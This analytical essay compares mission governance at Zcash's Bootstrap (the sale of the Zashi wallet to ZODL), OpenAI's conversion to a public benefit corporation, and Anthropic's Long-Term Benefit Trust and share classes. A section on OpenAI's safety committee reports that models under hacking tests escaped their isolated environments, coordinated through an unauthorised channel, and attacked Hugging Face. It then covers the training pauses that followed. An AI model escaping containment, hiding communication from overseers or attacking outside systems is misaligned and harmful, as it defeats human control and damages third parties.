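The insiders pay the penalties personally. Suppose a wallet is worth $8 million and its former managers buy it for $1.5 million. The first tax is 25% of their $6.5 million excess benefit, or about $1.6 million, and it rises to 200%, or $13 million, if they do not correct the problem. These rates come from Bootstrap's *Q4 2025 Retroactive Grant Disbursement and Governance Integrity*. The tax agency or a state attorney general could also pursue the charity itself.

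Directors can protect a sale through what lawyers call a safe harbour. The IRS presumes that the price was fair, unless it can show otherwise, if three conditions are met:

1. Directors with no stake in the deal approve it in advance.
2. They rely on suitable evidence of what the asset is worth.
3. They record their reasons at the time.

Swihart could not approve the sale because he was on both sides of it. Paul Brigner, an ECC vice-president who also sat on Bootstrap's board, gave up a planned job at the new company and declared himself free of conflict. The other directors disagreed, since he still worked under Swihart, who had hired him twice. Their objection was sound, because a director whose pay depends on the buyer's future chief executive is poorly placed to protect the seller's interests. The promoter's side drafted a resolution for the board to waive both men's conflicts, but the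 directors understood from their lawyers that a waiver would not work.

The draft resolution cited three "independent" valuations. The first, labelled a market valuation, estimated the cost of rebuilding the wallet, and Swihart alone had handled hiring the firm that produced it. The second was an internal audit of costs, which the board says it never saw. The third was the buyers' own offer, made without rival bidders. The promoter then suggested signing first and settling the value later, which would have meant the directors approved the deal without knowing the price.

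Rebuilding cost is a defensible way to value open-source software. Anyone could copy Zashi's code, so nobody had reason to pay much for the code alone. But the new company would also get the name, the existing users and the fees, and the valuation left out some of the assets in the transfer. The offer came to about $167,000 a year, or roughly two weeks of the wallet's revenue at the late-2025 rate. That rate was probably unusually high because the price of ZEC was soaring, and the wallet's profit would have been lower than its revenue. Even so, an asset that brought in millions a year was probably worth more than $1.5 million paid over nine years.

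The board's claim that it had "no discretion" was less convincing, because the safe harbour is optional. A sale outside it can still be legal if the price is fair, though the directors and buyers lose the presumption in their favour. The staff cited advice from the law firm Bryan Cave that the deal was "legally permissible and not uncommon". The board replied that this phrase came at the start of a memo whose next fifteen or so pages explained the procedure to follow. If so, both sides were quoting the same advice, and the law allowed the sale only if the parties followed the procedure.

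There was also a practical objection to a slow process, since a wallet whose developers are about to leave loses value every week. According to an employee's letter, the director Zaki Manian said that if the asset's value went to zero after an extensive process, "we have fulfilled our obligations". The board explained that he was describing its legal duty and did not want that result. That may be an accurate description of the duty, but the people who had built the wallet understandably found it alarming.

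### The team walks out

On 2 January 2026 the board put Swihart on paid leave, and Manian later became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brigner as a director. According to staff, within 45 minutes of suspending Swihart it told the finance director to sell about 8,000 ZEC, worth $4 million. The finance director did not carry out the sale, and colleagues called the order insider trading and retaliation. The board answered that Bootstrap had only seven and a half months of spending in dollar-like assets. Selling was an ordinary precaution, and with hindsight a good one, since the same coins were worth about $1.7 million on 9 March. But ordering the sale so soon after the suspension looked very bad to the staff.

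Swihart left on 4 January, and nearly everyone else left on 6 January. He announced the departures on 7 January, saying that the board had "constructively discharged" the team. The Block's *Zcash developers quit, form new company after board clash* (2026) explains that constructive discharge is when an employer makes working conditions so bad that a resignation counts as a dismissal. Swihart also accused the board of "malicious governance actions" that conflicted with Zcash's mission of "building unstoppable private money", according to DL News' *Inside the Zcash drama* (2026).

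The claim that the board forced the team out looks weak. The board says it left Swihart's pay and benefits in place, and that he had repeatedly said he would start a new company in early January whether or not there was a deal. Most of the staff had also threatened to leave in an ultimatum before the suspension. The suspension may have united the staff and determined when they left.

The board did not clearly abandon the mission either. It wanted to keep the wallet from becoming what it called an "extractive walled garden", or else be paid enough to support other work on Zcash. Swihart's side thought a well-funded company would get private money to more people. Both positions fit Zcash's purpose, but Swihart and his colleagues would gain personally if theirs prevailed. A Zcash Foundation director, writing in a personal capacity in the forum thread *A message from the Bootstrap board*, blamed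 the dispute on errors that each side had mistaken for malice.

The Zcash network kept running after the team quit, but DL News reported that ZEC fell 20%. By 9 March the coin was trading at a little over $215, less than half its price on 8 January, even after rising nearly 10% that day. The dispute probably explains only part of this decline, because ZEC had risen about 770% in 2025, which left room for a large drop.

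### What the board still controlled

Bootstrap legally owned Zashi but had little practical control of it. The nonprofit says the departing staff did not hand over access to company accounts. Even before that, in December, the board had asked an employee to arrange a call with the staff. The call was not arranged, and the board had only a few of the staff's email addresses. In the NATS dispute, by contrast, CNCF held the domain and the code account and could refuse to hand them over. Bootstrap would have had to recover its accounts from the people it was arguing with, then hire new developers to maintain the wallet.

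Bootstrap still had a reasonable legal claim, which seems to have been valuable. The two sides had settled by early March, and *A message from the Bootstrap board*, by Fairless, Garman and colleagues, lists the terms. The developers' new company, Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), got the wallet. A ZODL team member said in a forum reply to Bootstrap that the company had paid $8 million.

| Asset | Before the split | After the settlement |
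|---|---|---|
| Zashi's code | Open source, developed at ECC | Open source, developed at ZODL |
| Zashi's name and related rights | Bootstrap, through ECC | ZODL |
| Development team | ECC | ZODL |
| Treasury | Bootstrap and ECC | Bootstrap, with about $10 million plus the sale price |
| Main Zcash website and X account | Bootstrap, through ECC | Zcash Foundation |
| A key to the development fund's "lockbox" | Bootstrap | Bootstrap gave it up |

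The treasury figure also comes from ZODL's side. The same team member said that $8 million was more than four times what independent firms thought the wallet was worth, and that the alternative was to build a new one and make users switch to it. The payment therefore bought continuity and probably also legal certainty, since investors would hesitate to fund a company whose main product a charity might reclaim.

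Almost nothing changed for users. ZODL took over the app listings and renamed Zashi to Zodl in an ordinary update. In its first update under the new name, ZODL reported 37,300 unique installations on Apple devices and a base of 13,900 on Android. The price works out to about $156 per installation.

On 9 March ZODL announced that it had raised more than $25 million from investors including Paradigm, a16z crypto and Coinbase Ventures, according to The Defiant's *Zcash Dev Team's New Company Raises $25M in Seed Round*. Cypherpunk, which owned about 1.8% of all ZEC, invested $5 million. Swihart had been advising Cypherpunk since December, when he was still running Bootstrap. ZODL now has some shareholders who profit when the coin's price rises, much like the backers of Ethlabs.

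The charity's rules helped raise the price from $1.5 million to $8 million, but they did less to protect the wallet's purpose. The board had said that a transfer should keep equivalent safeguards for the public, bring in a proper price, or, ideally, do some of both. The terms it announced include no promise to keep the wallet open source or to protect users' privacy. ZecHub's *Wallets*, a community directory, lists Zodl as open source, but those terms would not stop ZODL from changing that in later versions.

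Bootstrap's loss of influence soon showed in its funding. In November 2025 coin holders had approved a grant of about $2.67 million to Bootstrap and ECC for work already done. The money was to come from a fund that several organisations guard, and any two of them can veto a grant they consider harmful to users or contrary to the community's values. In March 2026 two of them, Shielded Labs and the Zcash Foundation, vetoed the grant in their *Statement on the Bootstrap / ECC Q4 2025 Retroactive Grant* because the people who had done the work had left. They invited Bootstrap to ask for a new vote.

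Bootstrap argued that a veto might break the same tax rules, because it would leave more money in the fund for Bootstrap's former insiders to apply for. This argument seems weak, since independent bodies made the decision and ZODL had not received the money. Bootstrap's better argument was that coin holders had voted to pay a named organisation for finished work, and the veto changed the result afterwards. But Bootstrap had already sold that work in a deal that let it keep the treasury, which weakened its case.

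Bootstrap has since renamed itself Sovright and turned to mining. It had warned that one pool held 46% of Zcash's mining power on average, and that another, with about 24%, had refused to process shielded payments since 2017. In June 2026 it launched a test version of its own pool, open to miners of any size, as The Energy Mag's *Sovright Launches Zcash Mining Pool Testnet With Shielded Payouts* (2026) reports. This is a sensible use of a charity's money because nobody needs to earn a return on it.

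### Would an ordinary company have been better?

In a16z crypto's *The end of the foundation era in crypto* (2025), Miles Jennings, the firm's head of policy and general counsel, had argued that crypto should give up foundations altogether. He writes that many projects set them up to satisfy US securities regulators. Regulators considered whether a token's value depended on its founders' efforts, so founders had reason to hand their work to a body that appeared independent. Bills in Congress would instead base the test on whether anyone controls the network. If they pass, he argues, founders can work openly through a company and the separate foundation has no purpose.

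Jennings also thinks foundations work badly. They spend money from token sales with no profits or shareholder feedback to show whether they are spending it well. They cannot offer staff shares, and many cannot legally run a consumer business even if one would help the network. Some have become gatekeepers that control the treasury and the right to upgrade the software. He makes an exception for the Ethereum Foundation, which he calls a boon to its network.

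His employer has a financial interest in this conclusion. A venture capital firm can buy shares in a company but not in a charity, and a16z crypto later invested in ZODL. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to check it against cases such as this one.

The Zcash case supports him on raising money. Bootstrap had searched for funds for much of two years, while ZODL raised $25 million about two months after the team left. Capozzalo and Russo similarly write that nonprofits protect a mission well but struggle with speed and competition, and that wallets are businesses. But they go too far in saying that Bootstrap's nonprofit constraints blocked the commercial path, since the same board, under the same law, sold the wallet within about two months once the buyers offered more.

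The case is much worse for Jennings's view of accountability. ECC was already a company, with a chief executive, a product and revenue. The conflict arose when its managers wanted to buy that product for themselves. Independent directors at an ordinary company would also have had to question such a deal. The prospect of profit gave the managers a strong incentive to pay the charity as little as possible.

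Jennings accepts that a company may favour its shareholders over token holders, and that the proposed laws would give token holders no legal claim on its efforts. He suggests several protections, such as making the company a public benefit corporation, or having it sign contracts that keep its technology open and let token holders reclaim payments if it misbehaves. The developers took his main advice, but apparently without these protections, since the announcements of ZODL's settlement and funding don't mention any of them.

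They could leave together because the code was open, nobody needed permission to use the network, and investors were ready to fund them. Any board would find such a threat hard to resist under those conditions, as OpenAI's directors had found in November 2023. Bootstrap could make it harder for the developers to leave, but it could not stop them or run the wallet without them.

Capozzalo and Russo report that Uniswap, a crypto exchange that runs on smart contracts, voted to approve "Unification," a plan to clarify the relationship between its token holders and the company that builds its product. Zcash's coin holders could vote on grants, but the sale of Zashi was a private matter between Bootstrap's board and its former staff.

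## OpenAI: from nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

The Zcash walkout had a precedent at OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board took him back within five days. The nonprofit still ran the whole business then. Since October 2025, a company with outside shareholders has run it, while the nonprofit appoints that company's directors and can block the release of unsafe models.

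### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In the certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the founders wrote that the nonprofit was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. OpenAI told California's charity regulator that it wanted to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The directors elected their own successors, so no donor or investor could replace them.

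In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve it. Because OpenAI worried that a race to build AGI could leave no time for safety precautions, it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

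Few companies would promise, as OpenAI did, to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. But OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values, whether the rival is ahead, and on what terms to help, so it never has to stop as long as it believes it is in the lead.

### The cap on profits

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars and could not raise that much in donations. It created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

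An early investor who put in $10 million would have returns capped at $1 billion. If the stake produced $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it produced $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI later explained that without a cap it might try "to capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. That reasoning is sound for very large returns, but an investor who has made five times their money has as much reason as any other shareholder to want the next product released quickly.

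### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many of these employees also owned stakes they were about to sell in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

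Microsoft and the staff were superstakeholders, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses the term, because they could stop OpenAI's work by leaving. Because Microsoft provided OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, the employees could have resumed much of their work there. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept the nonprofit's name and legal powers but had almost nobody to supervise.

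The crisis is weaker evidence that investors can overturn a safety decision. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety. Even so, the board's power to dismiss a chief executive failed when the directors used it, whatever their reasons.

### A plan to separate the company from the nonprofit

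In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit company without profit caps, according to The Fletcher School. That December OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business, with the nonprofit owning shares in it and funding charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already reviewing OpenAI's plans, much as California's attorney general had examined the .org sale. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

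In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though it still intended to remove the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California that the coalition behind the petition had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. But the coalition had been right to worry about the first plan, which OpenAI had dropped only ten days earlier.

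The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

| | Before 2025 | December 2024 proposal | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board |
| Who appoints directors | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders | The nonprofit |
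| Who can remove them | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders | The nonprofit, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never, since directors balance the two | On safety and security |
| The nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

The attorneys general could effectively veto the restructuring, and after their review the nonprofit had far more power than OpenAI had first proposed. But it lost its direct management of the business and the rule that the mission always comes first.

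### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring. This confuses control with ownership, which determines who benefits as the company grows. When the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

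The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which only it holds. This stock lets it appoint every director, however small its financial stake. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company but could not appoint any directors. Microsoft's influence comes partly from selling OpenAI cloud services, of which OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

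Shareholders can also remove directors, though OpenAI's summary omits this. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes, and shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. Under the original stakes, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74%, so removing a director without the Foundation's votes would take about nine-tenths of their shares, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so shareholders could not install their own directors.

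A bigger weakness is that the Foundation can give up its Class N stock whenever its board chooses. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a serious cut in its Class N rights. To stop the change, the attorney general would then have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of the company they were responsible for supervising.

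### The attorneys general's conditions

Not For Private Gain counts twenty concessions. The most important, from California's memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
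- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, and a second Foundation director must also stay off it within a year.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

The first condition is unusually strict for a PBC. Its scope is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its powers or explained what counts as a safety decision. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission could easily conflict.

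The attorneys general also required OpenAI to adopt the Charter. Delaware's attorney general wants the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission, and California's memorandum requires the company to publish them. Neither state required OpenAI to put the Charter's promise to stop competing in its certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain argues would be necessary to make the promise legally binding.

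### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its old profit caps, but a hypothetical example shows that investors gain from their removal if the company produces far more than the caps would have let them keep. Suppose the caps allowed investors $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI produced $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion from its old 2% share and would now receive $130 billion from its new 26% share. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but would now receive $2.6 trillion.

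The Foundation is therefore better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, and much worse off if AGI produces almost unlimited wealth, which is the case the cap was meant for. The warrant would narrow the gap by giving the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI has not said how many. The critics point out that the warrant could tempt the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

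According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair-value deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely one thinks enormous returns are. The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. It could have decided not to sell AGI at all, because Microsoft's rights excluded it, but the new agreement removed that exclusion.

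### How "safely" left the tax filings

US charities describe their mission in yearly tax filings. Gioino lists OpenAI's wording for each year.

| Tax years | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | The same |
| 2022–2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same |
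| 2024 | No mention | No mention |

Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained "safely", but the word appears in that list only from 2022. Willison (2026) compared the versions in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that in 2024 OpenAI deleted almost all of the statement, including "safely", leaving one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The short version does match the mission in the 2018 Charter, where a section on long-term safety follows it. The new wording is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's goals suddenly changed in 2024.

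Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who drew attention to the change, worries that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for a word no longer in the mission. The attorneys general's first condition makes this more serious because directors now have to judge safety questions by the mission alone. They could read "benefits all of humanity" as a reason to wait for better safeguards or as a reason to release a useful model sooner. The Charter points towards the first reading, so the attorneys general had good reason to insist on it.

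### What the Musk verdict decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted Altman off the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

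The decision depended on when Musk knew enough to sue. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, and the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Musk had argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the finding was "substantive" and that the jury had rejected Musk's stories. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said there was strong evidence of a breach and planned to appeal.

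A three-year limit on filing suit works poorly when an organization's mission changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and removed the caps on investors' returns in 2025. A donor who waited to see whether the for-profit arm would take over could lose the right to sue, while one who sued immediately would have had little evidence. The 2025 agreements help because they give the attorneys general specific promises to enforce.

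### The safety committee and the attack on Hugging Face

Kolter testified at the trial that his committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had delayed others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). So the Foundation has used its main safety power. It is hard to say whether the delays hurt the company much without knowing why the committee requested them or how long they lasted.

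The committee's role in the year's worst incident is also unclear. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped from their isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents, meaning copies of the models working on separate tasks, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

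On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. It did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until that company reported the break-in. Not For Private Gain suggests that OpenAI may have broken the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. It would have done so if staff kept the tests going to save money or release a model sooner. Nobody has published evidence of this, and staff may have misjudged the danger instead.

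### Two pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in parts of its AI development, its first for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

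OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it adopted in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards for a model that reaches this threshold, even during development. OpenAI followed this rule more than a year after writing it, even though doing so set the company back somewhat. This is better evidence of commitment than the mission statement, although the recent attack had also given the company a strong practical reason to stop.

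OpenAI did not follow the whole policy. It had planned to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, because the existing text did not specify what safeguards such a model would need. It began the update only when Astra was close to that threshold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, while other work stayed paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI's own leaders decided when it was safe to continue.

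OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Stopping again so soon suggests that the August pause was more than a public gesture, but also that the first repairs were incomplete.

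### New safety rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain calls the newer policy "watered-down". The newer policy mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the older one also covers models it uses internally. It also leaves out the commitment to stop development at the Critical threshold and makes outside advice optional.

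A company may reasonably promise more than the law requires. But OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks the newer policy, and its strongest promises are outside that policy, so it could abandon them with the least legal consequence.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so this was more a direction than a firm rule.

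### Three dismissals and a new director

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researchers had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

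The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to protect confidential information, but it can enforce a legitimate rule too harshly. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other staff from raising problems, as the three researchers fear. This matters a good deal because the Foundation's committee probably relies on employees to learn what is going wrong. Its members are part-time and, in September, had no dedicated staff that outsiders knew of.

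The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The Foundation now has two directors who do not serve on the company's board, as the attorneys general required. Most of its other directors still serve on both boards.

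### Promises kept, changed and dropped

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed five principles for OpenAI but left out the Charter's promise to stop competing. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, so Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. Altman made a much looser commitment, writing that OpenAI might have to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain the omission.

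| Commitment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Changed: it appoints the directors and can block releases, but no longer manages the company |
| Investors' returns have a cap | Dropped in 2025 |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | Dropped, apart from its safety powers and its choice of directors |
| OpenAI will help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first | Still in the Charter, but never tested |
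| Development stops at the Critical threshold until safeguards are adequate | Partly kept: OpenAI paused, but had not defined the safeguards beforehand |
| A second Foundation director stays off the company's board | Kept |

OpenAI may soon find it hard to ignore its promise to help a rival. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of that year. If he is right, close competitors could probably meet the two-year trigger as well. OpenAI has not said who would judge whether one of them was ahead.

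### Towards a stock market listing

By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and AP reported that the company was moving towards a stock market listing that could be one of the largest ever. By September the press was reporting that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner.

If OpenAI went public, shareholders could much more easily sue over how directors balance profit and purpose. At that valuation, the stake they need to sue would fall from about $17 billion of stock to $2 million. Directors could still argue that they are not allowed to consider profit in safety decisions, but this defence would not cover decisions about prices, lobbying or most new products.

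The Foundation should be able to keep control after a listing, because the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create almost any new stock with a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The Foundation's board would have to insist on this, and most of its members are also directors of the company that would be selling the shares.

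## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and public stockholders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI did. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. To hold its directors to that purpose, Anthropic created a trust that owns a single share and elects most of the board.

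### The trustees

In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company describes the trust as an independent body of "five financially disinterested members". They may not directly own Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four people who held seats in October, when the fifth was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
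- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, once chaired the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a physicist at Harvard.

The trustees choose their fellow trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Many charity boards also choose their own members. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

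Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support this view. The trustees have experience of large institutions and national security, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

The trust could at first elect only some of the directors, and its share of the board was meant to grow. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven. In practice it soon lost its majority, because Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei,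 could break a tie.

### Who can overrule the trust

Under Anthropic's original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This worried critics from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a warning by the scholars Fried and Reiter about bodies meant to guard a company's mission. The report still described the investors' power to end the trust as a key difference from OpenAI.

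The override provision was hard to examine. When loops read the company's charter that autumn, it gave stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. The trust agreement, where loops presumed the override was, was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported four days before Anthropic filed to go public that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

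A way to overrule the trust seems to have survived the filing, but outside investors can no longer use it alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the October document that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that has no financial value and lets them vote only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic also warned buyers of ordinary shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of stockholder votes.

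The trust is therefore better protected against investors than against the founders. Requiring employees to agree makes an override harder, but employees are not neutral. Most of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, when many were about to sell shares. Anthropic's staff might have similar reasons to side with the founders if the trustees delayed a profitable model.

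### Votes and ownership at the listing

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes, which separate financial ownership from control.

| Class | Holder | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company of seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on other matters, including the other three directors |
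| A | Public stockholders, founders and others | Yes | The remaining 49.9% |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The trust's majority may be less secure than the table suggests. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may need someone else's agreement to fill it.

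The members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Public stockholders therefore have real influence only when the founders are divided.

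Each founder held about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven together owned roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all did, they would own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Giving the shares away would reduce their financial incentive to chase growth, but it would also leave control with people who had much less money to lose from a bad decision.

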